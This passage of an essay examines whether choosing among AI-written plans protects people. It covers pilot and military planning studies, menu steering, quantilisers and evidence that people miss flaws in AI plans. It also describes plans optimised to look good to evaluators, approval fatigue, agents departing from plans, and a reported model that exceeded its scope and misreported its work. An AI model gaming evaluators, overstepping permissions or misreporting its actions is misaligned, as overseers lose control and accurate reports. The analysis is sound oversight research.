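| 3 | chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | chose the shorter northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

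In the first case, all the pilots' routes were acceptable, but most of the sketchers stayed further from the storm. They had to build their route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where they could turn towards their destination. They saw that the shorter leg passed close to the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the 20 other pilots looked at the computer's whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine. None of the 20 worked out routes on both sides of the storm, while four of the sketchers did.

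The second case favoured the computer. Four of the sketchers went south, into headwinds, a route that took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the real test. The computer's eastern route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, and a western route was safer. Four pilots with the automatic version went east, compared with one sketcher. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. That is correct, but the difference is only three pilots. If the two versions were equally likely to mislead people, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time.

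The pilots' behaviour is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group, so they didn't simply accept the suggestion. Several plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third, rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the eastern route without examining it as strictly. The suggestion worked as a default that they would fly unless another route passed a harder test. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

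The sketcher who went east chose that direction without any suggestion. He built his route one leg at a time, each time picking the next point that was further from the nearest storm, and never compared the two directions as a whole. Afterwards he said west was better. Another sketcher flew around the entire storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the idea that making people do more of the work is enough to prevent bad choices.

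The fourth case was a choice between passing north and south of a single storm. Pilots in every group disagreed about how much safety margin was worth an extra three minutes, and the computer's route had no clear effect. Layton and colleagues conclude from this case that people need tools to create their own alternatives, because nobody can say objectively which of these pilots was right.

They also suggested showing pilots a short menu of the best route in each direction instead of a single recommendation. They didn't test this, and they warned that people might fixate on the computer's routes and overlook a better one that it had missed.

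### Does it help to look at the problem first?

The pilots' results in the third case suggest that the computer's suggestions may have steered their choices. The eastern route was most popular when pilots saw it immediately, less popular when they had to ask for a suggestion, and least popular when the computer made none. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, covered both groups and concluded that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect how a person judges the situation and the alternatives when it comes early in their own evaluation.

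In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder took this to mean that the effect shrinks if people explore the problem before they see the computer's answer, and tried to reproduce it. Weasel is a program that lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, so that military planners can prepare for each one. The researchers gave 18 people from the US Army and Air Force three scenarios. In one, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guards all the approaches.

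Each participant used three methods, one per scenario. In two, they wrote their own list before seeing Weasel's, and in the third they saw Weasel's list first. Of the five people who repeated the program's omission, four had written their own list first and three were experts. Only one person made the same mistake when working by hand.

The "four out of five" result is weaker than it looks. If each method went to a third of the participants in that scenario, 12 people worked first and 6 saw Weasel's list first, so 4 of the 12 copied the omission, compared with 1 of the 6. Five cases are too few to say which order is safer. One of the methods also made people choose between their whole list and Weasel's, so anyone who preferred Weasel's list overall got its omission too.

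Still, there was no sign that working first protected anyone. A gap in a list may be harder to notice than a dangerous route, because nothing on the screen looks worrying. That makes the Weasel scenario closer to the councillor's problem with A, C and F than the thunderstorms were. Weasel did raise the average quality of participants' lists across the three scenarios, mostly for the less experienced, so withdrawing the program would also have done some harm.

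### Steering that nobody intended

A planner can produce the councillor's menu by following sensible rules. Suppose she worries about fuel shipments and excludes plans that import more than 35% of the town's energy, which leaves A, B, C and F. She then applies the max-min rule from the section on short lists, starting with A. F comes next, at a distance of 70, and B and C tie for third place at a distance of 10. If she takes C, her menu is A, C and F, though she may never have considered the ridge.

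A distance measure that leaves out what people care about can do the same. Suppose the software goes through the plans from cheapest to most expensive and drops any plan whose import share is within 10 points of one already on the list. B, C, D and F count as near-copies of A, so only A and E remain. The resident who minds imports as well as wind loses D, her favourite, and picks A, which has 60% wind compared with D's 20%.

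Planners who are told that their menu steered people may take this as an accusation of bad faith. It helps to explain that the check tests for an effect on the choice and can't show whether the effect came from a careless rule, a wrong forecast, or a person or AI system with a preference.

### Checks and what they cost

The planner randomly gives people different starting designs, or the same plans in a different order, and compares what they choose. In Longyearbyen, the researchers could have started 63 residents from a cheap design and 63 from an expensive one. About 30 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect as strong as the one on carbon capture in my2050, where the two finished designs led to 44% and 12%. Detecting a difference between 35% and 25% would take more than 300 in each group, which few towns could recruit.

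The software change is small. A council of nine is too small to measure anything this way, but varying the order at least avoids pushing all nine members in the same direction. The check can't detect missing plans, because every group might still be choosing among A, C and F.

Before seeing the menu, the councillor writes down what he wants, for example "as little wind as possible, for up to 10% extra cost". The planner can then run the model with that goal and compare the result with the menu. Here the lowest wind share on the menu is 35% and the lowest the model can find is 10%, so the menu leaves out plans much closer to what he wants. His written goal is useful as a record even if writing it down doesn't make people better at resisting a suggestion. The results from the pilots and the Weasel participants leave it uncertain whether it does.

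Asking people for their own ideas first takes about an extra half hour per person. People may feel bound to defend an idea they announced in public, so it's better to ask privately. It's also safer to ask for aims than for a complete plan, since even some of the expert pilots who sketched their own routes overlooked the wind.

**A second generator**, either another modeller or a different AI system, gets the same brief without seeing the first menu. If its plans include D and E, the first menu has a gap. This can find omissions and mistakes that only one generator makes, but not those that both share. Two programs that both treated the forecast as certain could both have sent the pilots east, and their agreement would have looked reassuring. Jiang and colleagues found that language models from different companies often give similar answers, so a second model isn't necessarily independent.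 Changing the data or the assumptions helps more.

This check takes the most effort because it can double the work. In a simpler version, the second modeller only has to find a plan within the cost slack that somebody might like better than everything on the menu. In the town, that takes one run to minimise wind, which returns E.

**Publishing what was left out.** The planner lists the plans left off the menu and gives a reason for each. Releasing Bochum's 691 plans as a spreadsheet would be easy, but hardly anyone would read it, and a menu-setter with something to hide could rely on that. A comparison of ranges is much quicker to read.

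| | On the menu (A, C, F) | All six plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 35–62% | 10–62% |
| Solar | 5–45% | 5–45% |
| Imported fuel | 20–33% | 20–70% |
| Cost | 100–109 | 100–109 |

The menu looks complete on solar and cost. The councillor can see in the first row that plans with far less wind exist, and he can ask for one. If a council has time for only one check, this is probably the best one, because it finds the problem that did the most damage in the town and needs no extra participants. It can't reveal plans the model never generated, and it covers only the quantities somebody thought to list.

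One check is to ask for a second choice from a different menu. After the councillor picks A from A, C and F, the planner adds E and asks again. If he switches to E, the first menu lacked something he wanted. If he switches to F, there is another reason, because F was on the first menu and neither A nor F has changed. He may have been unsure between them, or the order of the plans or a decoy may have influenced him.

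If he picks A again, the planner learns less, because he may prefer it or may not want to look as if he made a mistake. She can avoid this by first showing each half of the council a different menu and comparing their choices before anyone votes. The check takes another meeting and may reopen an argument that people thought they had finished, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse. It has to come before the town signs a contract for the turbines.

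## Judging whether choice among AI-written plans is a safeguard

So far, the town's planner has chosen which plans to offer, and an optimisation model has done the calculations. An AI system could take over much of the planner's work by reading the council's brief, writing the plans and describing them to the councillors. Some AI safety researchers think that letting people choose among an AI's plans could protect them from dangerous ones.

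In full, it would work like this:

1. People state the goal and the limits, such as a budget and a rule that the town must have enough energy in every hour of January.
2. An AI system writes several plans that differ from one another.
3. A separate program checks each plan against fixed requirements and discards the plans that fail.
4. A person compares the remaining plans and picks one, or refuses them all.
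5. An AI system, perhaps a different one, carries out the chosen plan within limits on time, money and access.

### The case for it

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for most of these steps in an essay on what he calls the open agency model. He would divide the work, whereas much writing about AI risk imagines a single powerful agent that hides its goals and plans. In his model, generative models, such as language models, write varied proposals. Various critics help choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen actions in small steps, with budgets, schedules and monitoring.

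Drexler argues that generative models suit this role because they produce varied outputs on request, and people already throw most of those outputs away. The goal is part of the request, so people can change it by writing a new request, whereas an agent with its own goal might resist the change. The plans also have to be written out for other systems to act on them, so people can often read them. Drexler thinks a badly explained plan is a good one to reject. He expects the division of roles to make failures less catastrophic even if the AI systems only roughly do what people intend.

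In a discussion of the essay *The Open Agency Model*, one reader objects that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift in a direction nobody wants, as companies made up of good people sometimes do. The reader adds that the goals of large organisations can be very hard to change. This objection matters more for a network of AI systems that runs the town's grid for 20 years than for a single request for plans.

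*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a framework for the checks in step 3. It defines a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must hold, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the town, the specification could be that the chance of a blackout in any winter stays below 1 in 100. The world model would cover weather, demand and equipment, but it wouldn't need to include school timetables. Where it has to simplify, it should overstate the danger, for example by assuming every fuel ship arrives two weeks late.

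The guarantee applies to the world model, so it covers the real town only as far as the model is right. For example, a guarantee based on a single year's weather would give little assurance about a much colder winter.

Research on mild optimisation gives a reason to avoid the plan with the best score. Every score leaves something out, and a program that searches hard enough for the highest score will tend to find plans that do well because of the omission. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which takes a pool of ordinary plans, such as those human planners might write, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top slice. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would be a disaster and the score doesn't reflect this. A program that always takes the highest-scoring plan might pick a disaster every time. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% would do so at most 1% of the time,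 because even if all the disastrous plans were in that slice, they would make up only 1% of it.

A menu weakens this limit somewhat. If the town shows four plans from the top slice, the chance that at least one is a disaster is at most 4%, and a chooser who prefers the disastrous plan will pick it.

A cost slack seems similar, but it relaxes only the optimization of cost, and the search still pushes wind, solar or some other quantity to an extreme. Drawing plans at random from the near-optimal space would be closer to Taylor's idea.

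### What a person adds once every plan has passed

If the checks worked perfectly and covered everything that could go badly wrong, every plan on the menu would be safe, and the council could pick one at random without endangering anyone. The councillors' choice would still matter because the plans differ in other ways, such as the number of turbines on the ridge. That is a good reason to let people choose, but choosing would not make them any safer.

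The choice protects the town only when the checks miss a problem that the chooser knows enough to spot. For example, a councillor who fishes may know that the harbour silts up in winter, so the fuel ships that plan E relies on can't always dock. If the menu contains A and E, she can argue against E. If every plan needs just as many ships, she can only refuse the whole menu. If the description mentions imports but not how they arrive, she may never think of the harbour.

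Local knowledge like this is the strongest argument for having a person choose, because a verifier can't check for a problem that nobody put into its model. The same councillor is much less likely to notice a mistake in the demand forecast or the storage calculation.

### Four plans, each flawed one time in five

Suppose each plan has a 20% chance of a serious flaw that the checks missed, and the chooser has to pick one. The table shows how much protection a menu could offer by giving the chance that she ends up with a flawed plan.

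| Plans on the menu | She can't tell which are flawed | She sees every flaw, and flaws are independent | She sees every flaw, but half the risk is shared | Flawed plans look better to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 11.1% | 36% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.16% | 10.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 20% | under 0.001% | 10.0% | 89% |

If each plan has a 20% chance of being flawed, a person who can't tell flawed plans from sound ones will pick a flawed one 20% of the time, however many plans they see. A person who can always tell will pick a flawed plan only when all the plans are flawed. With four plans and independent flaws, the chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

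In the fourth column, half of the 20% comes from one shared cause, such as a wrong forecast of winter demand. One time in ten the forecast is wrong, and every plan is flawed. When the forecast is right, each plan still has an 11.1% chance of a flaw of its own, which keeps the total at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111). Even a perfect judge now fails about 10% of the time:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁴ ≈ 0.1001

Going from four plans to ten makes almost no difference.

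The last column describes a chooser who prefers a flawed plan whenever there is one. This can easily happen when the flaw makes a plan look cheaper than the others, for example if the plan leaves out storage that the town needs in January and the checks miss it. With four plans, there is a 59% chance that at least one is flawed, so this chooser would be safer with a single plan than with a menu.

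Real choosers are probably somewhere in between, and they can usually reject every plan. Suppose a fifth of plans are flawed, and the chooser notices half of all flaws, rejects those plans and picks at random from the rest. If she sees a single plan, she accepts a flawed one 10% of the time and sends the plan back another 10% of the time. If she sees four plans with independent flaws, she almost never has to send them all back, but she picks a flawed one 11.1% of the time. The menu makes her less likely to need another plan, but it doesn't lower her chance of choosing a flawed one.

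A menu can make her safer if comparing plans helps her notice flaws. If comparison raised the share of flaws she notices from a half to three quarters, her risk would fall from 11.1% to 5.9%. Whether a menu protects people therefore depends largely on how well they spot flaws in AI-written plans, and on whether comparison helps them do so.

### Whether people notice flaws in an AI system's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an AI assistant that did everyday jobs in a simulation. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six jobs and then carried it out. Three of the six plans had mistakes. Some participants could edit the plans, some could step in while the assistant worked, some could do both and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

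The table covers the people who couldn't edit the plans. The last column gives the result when the assistant worked without any human involvement.

| Job | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card debt | flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | flawed | 94% | 44% |
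| Setting alarms | correct | 96% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 85% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted flawed plans and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was good.

The result is a little less alarming because the flaws were partly technical. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who forgot it. The credit card plan worked 78% of the time despite its flaw, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome. This doesn't apply to the currency plan, which 84% trusted although it never worked.

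Plans were slightly worse overall when people could edit them. Editing raised the quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited the three correct plans, whose quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes, but this may not make the chooser's job easier. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed a visible check, and sometimes code with a defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks and were still confident in their judgement. Some did only general checks that couldn't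 have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

A chooser in step 4 is in a similar position. The verifier has already removed every plan with a visible failure, so any remaining flaws are silent. Showing a green tick beside each plan could make matters worse if people take it to mean that somebody has checked everything.

The level of detail also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details, such as a wrong account number in a payment. Showing every step doesn't fully solve this. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) found that people who read its long record of steps missed small errors with serious effects. The researchers then designed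 a display that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make them more accurate.

### When people see two answers

None of these studies offered people a choice of plans. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer, although its participants answered questions rather than choosing plans. The questions tested knowledge, understanding of long documents and the ability to spot deception, among other things. For the questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

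People working alone got 28.4% of these questions right. When they could see the two answers, they got 38.3% right, slightly more than the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller improvement could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions.

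That reading is fair, but it slightly understates the evidence for the menu. The model was wrong on about 62% of these questions, so the 5.3 points contributed roughly a third of the total gain. If that part of the gain is real, showing two answers helped some people avoid the model's mistakes.

However, the participants anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Someone who does this with a menu of plans is in effect reviewing only one, which is another reason to vary the order of the plans. The participants were also members of the public answering some very hard questions, and engineers reviewing a plan in their own field might do much better.

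### Making people question a plan

Another approach is to make people think about a plan before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of prompt with 214 people who were reviewing AI-written plans and drafts for office writing tasks. One asked them to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. The other asked how the result would change if a key step were different. Some people got both prompts and some got neither. The researchers planted errors in the drafts for three of the five tasks.

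People who got the assumptions prompt accepted flawed work least often, and people who got the "what if" prompt accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so the experiment only weakly supports using either one. People considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, which is another reason not to judge such tools by whether users like them.

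The study's robustness check makes the result harder to interpret. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between individuals and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of a correct judgement were 0.45 times those of the group with no prompt. The same model shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. The outcome may have been coded the wrong way round in one of the two analyses, since that would reverse both results. If so, the prompt may work rather well, but a council shouldn't rely on the prompt until someone confirms this.

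It still makes sense for the town to ask what the plans assume, because one wrong assumption shared by all of them can make them all fail. If every plan assumes that winter demand won't grow, a councillor can question that without knowing how to check the storage calculation.

### When all the plans share an error

The wrong demand forecast in the arithmetic is one example of how an AI system's errors can affect its plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews how errors in a system's observations, memory or model of how the world changes can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. If the same world model is used to write and check the plans, an error in it can affect every plan and also keep the verifier from detecting the problem.

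Drexler's answer is to use varied planners and critics. But he says his model describes roles, and that large AI models could in principle fill any or all of them. If one AI model fills several roles, much of the variety disappears. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of plans for AI agents, used the same small model to prepare plans, play the user and review results, and acknowledges that this permits correlated errors. Switching to another company's model may help less than hoped, because different models can give similar answers.

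The town's planner could instead get a second demand forecast from a different source and test every plan against it. If this cut the shared part of the risk from half to a tenth, a perfect judge's chance of ending up with a flawed plan would fall from 10% to about 2.1%. Adding plans to the menu could never lower the chance that far, so a second forecast is a better use of money than a fifth plan.

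A longer-term idea is to build world models that people can check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI systems that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that can be formally analyzed, so that they can detect and correct departures from what people specified. The paper cites earlier work on parts of the problem, but the complete approach is still a proposal.

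### Plans that are good at getting chosen

Some alignment researchers object to any arrangement in which an AI system searches for plans that an evaluator will rate highly. The evaluator, whether a person or a program, will make mistakes, so the search finds plans that the evaluator wrongly believes are good as well as plans that are good. A more powerful search can find more of these mistakes, including ones that nobody knew about. These researchers conclude that such a system is aligned with the evaluator's ratings, which is different from being aligned with what the evaluator wants.

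This could happen in the town without bad intent. Suppose the AI system's developer trains it on thousands of past choices, rewarding it each time a council picks one of its plans. If councils tend to pick plans with a low stated cost and a confident summary, the system will learn to write those. Flawed plans will then look better to the chooser, as in the last column of the table, and a longer menu will increase the risk. The system may also learn to write three weak plans beside the one the council is likely to accept, which would steer the council without omitting a good plan.

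Planners always have to rely on estimates of how plans would turn out, because a town can't build six energy systems and keep the best. There will therefore always be some risk of choosing a plan that scores well only because the evaluator made a mistake, but the size of that risk depends on how hard the system searches. It is much smaller for a quantiliser that picks from the better half of ordinary plans than for a system that tries a million versions of a plan against a simulated councillor.

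The town can also avoid using its own choices as training data, and it can pay for a critic whose only job is to find faults. Afterwards, it can check whether the menu favours plans that look better than they are. This is the case if the chosen plans regularly cost more than their descriptions stated, and by a wider margin than the rejected plans probably would have. The check would take years for energy systems but a few months for school bus routes.

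### When reviewers stop looking

An experiment lasts an hour, but a real reviewer may do the same job for years. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described becoming less careful after a run of good results: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

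Studies of software developers also suggest this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that people tend to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grows, and that 30.8% of survey respondents review its changes step by step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests from an agent stop paying attention to what they approve.

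Paying less attention to a reliable system is often reasonable, because checking takes time. But reviewers' attention falls as flaws become rarer, so a better AI system can leave them less prepared when a flaw does appear. A menu of plans adds to the work, since reviewing four plans carefully takes about four times as long as reviewing one, and someone with half an hour may skim all four.

An AI system could flag the plans it is unsure about so that people can concentrate on those, but this works only if its confidence is informative. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that is wrong because of a faulty assumption may still have high confidence.

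Asking people for fewer decisions is probably more useful. A council that chooses one energy plan in 20 years can give it several evenings, while a clerk who approves 60 small purchases a day can't give any of them much thought. For repeated decisions, a manager could occasionally include a plan with a known flaw among the options, before anything is at stake, and count how often people catch it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly argues that tests of oversight should measure how well people detect and correct problems, how long this takes and how tiring it is, not just whether an approval button exists.

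### When the system doesn't follow the plan

Choosing a good plan doesn't protect people if the AI system then does something else. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually booked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of the trips were booked correctly without human involvement, compared with 23% when people could step in while the assistant worked. This was the only task on which stepping in made a significant difference to the result.

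Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *From Plan to Action*, with 21,120 runs of a programming agent on four AI models. The standard instructions told the agent to find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix the code and check the fix, but nothing forced it to obey. GPT-5 mini usually skipped writing the test, while another model followed the four steps in order but added others. On a harder set of problems, the agents followed their plans 13% less closely on average.

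The researchers scored each run on three things: the share of planned steps that the agent took, the share it took in the right order, and whether it added steps of other kinds. The overall score is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. An agent that finds the bug, changes the code and stops has left out both tests. It gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing, so its overall score is

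(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The formula weights every step equally, but a person may have chosen the plan because it included a final check. She can't tell from a score of 0.63 that the agent left that check out.

Agents generally got better results when they followed the plan, and a reminder every five steps made them follow it more closely and solve more problems. But a poor plan was worse than no plan. A system that does exactly what people chose also carries out their mistakes, and some departures from the plan seemed to be sensible adjustments to the problem. A test should therefore judge separately whether the plan was good, whether the system followed it and whether the task succeeded, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) does in its instructions to evaluators.

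Reports from September 2026 show a more serious version of this problem. OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and communicating with users about its work.

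For a council, the two faults together would be worse than either alone, because if a system exceeds its authority and then reports that everything went to plan, the councillors will believe that their choice was carried out. The model's progress at other things may have been part of the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain described how hard it is to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

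The articles don't report how often the model did these things or describe a test in which it carried out a plan that someone had picked from a menu. They also show a protection that worked, because OpenAI found the behaviour before release by testing how the system acted. Someone choosing among plans by reading them can't do that.

The usual reply is to limit what the system can do, whatever the plan contains. The town could give it an account with a spending cap and access to approved suppliers only, require a signature before any contract, and log its actions in a separate system that it can't edit. Developers already take some precautions of this kind. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they say they "never know" how an agent will behave and experiment with agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the systems that matter. These limits protect the town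 even if the council chooses badly, so a cautious council would set them up before improving the menu.

### Where the pattern makes sense

School timetables suit this kind of choice well. A program can check that each timetable obeys the law and stays within the bus budget, and parents and officials understand the remaining differences, such as which schools finish early. If the choice turns out badly, the district can change it the following year. An AI system could probably write the timetables for people to choose from with little added danger.

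A town's energy supply is a harder case, because the council can't easily undo a wind farm. But the engineering checks are strong, and residents know things about the ridge and the harbour that no model includes. Offering a choice among AI-written plans is a plausible safeguard here if the planner tests the plans against a second forecast and keeps the right to refuse them all.

Drexler's examples include travel bookings, factories and new drugs. A travel customer is the best judge of what she wants, and she can compare the booking with the plan before she pays. With a factory or a drug, the protection comes mostly from later checks. Inspectors look at the building and trials test the drug, so there are several more chances to find a flaw that the chooser missed. A manager who picks one of five candidate drugs judges which disease matters most to the company, but nobody would rely on her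 reading of the plans to keep patients safe.

Choosing among plans is a much weaker safeguard for an AI agent with wide access to computer networks. A high-level plan to "update the security settings" can cover thousands of small actions, any of which could do damage, and the person who approved it would have seen none of them. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He and Zhang, 2026) found trade-offs between effort, control and risk when people edit the plans of several cooperating agents. Someone who wants more control has to put in more work, and she may break something by changing a plan she doesn't fully understand. In these cases, limits on access matter far more than the choice of plan.

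Some decisions leave no time for people to choose among plans. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be better for driving a car, where decisions follow one another quickly.

The hardest case is a plan from a system much more capable than the people reviewing it, for a problem nobody has solved before, such as running a country's defence against attacks by other AI systems. The verifier would have no past cases to learn from, the reviewers couldn't foresee most of the consequences, and a powerful search for plans they like could find many that they like only because of their mistakes. They could still say which outcomes they preferred, but they would have little chance of noticing that a plan wouldn't produce those outcomes.
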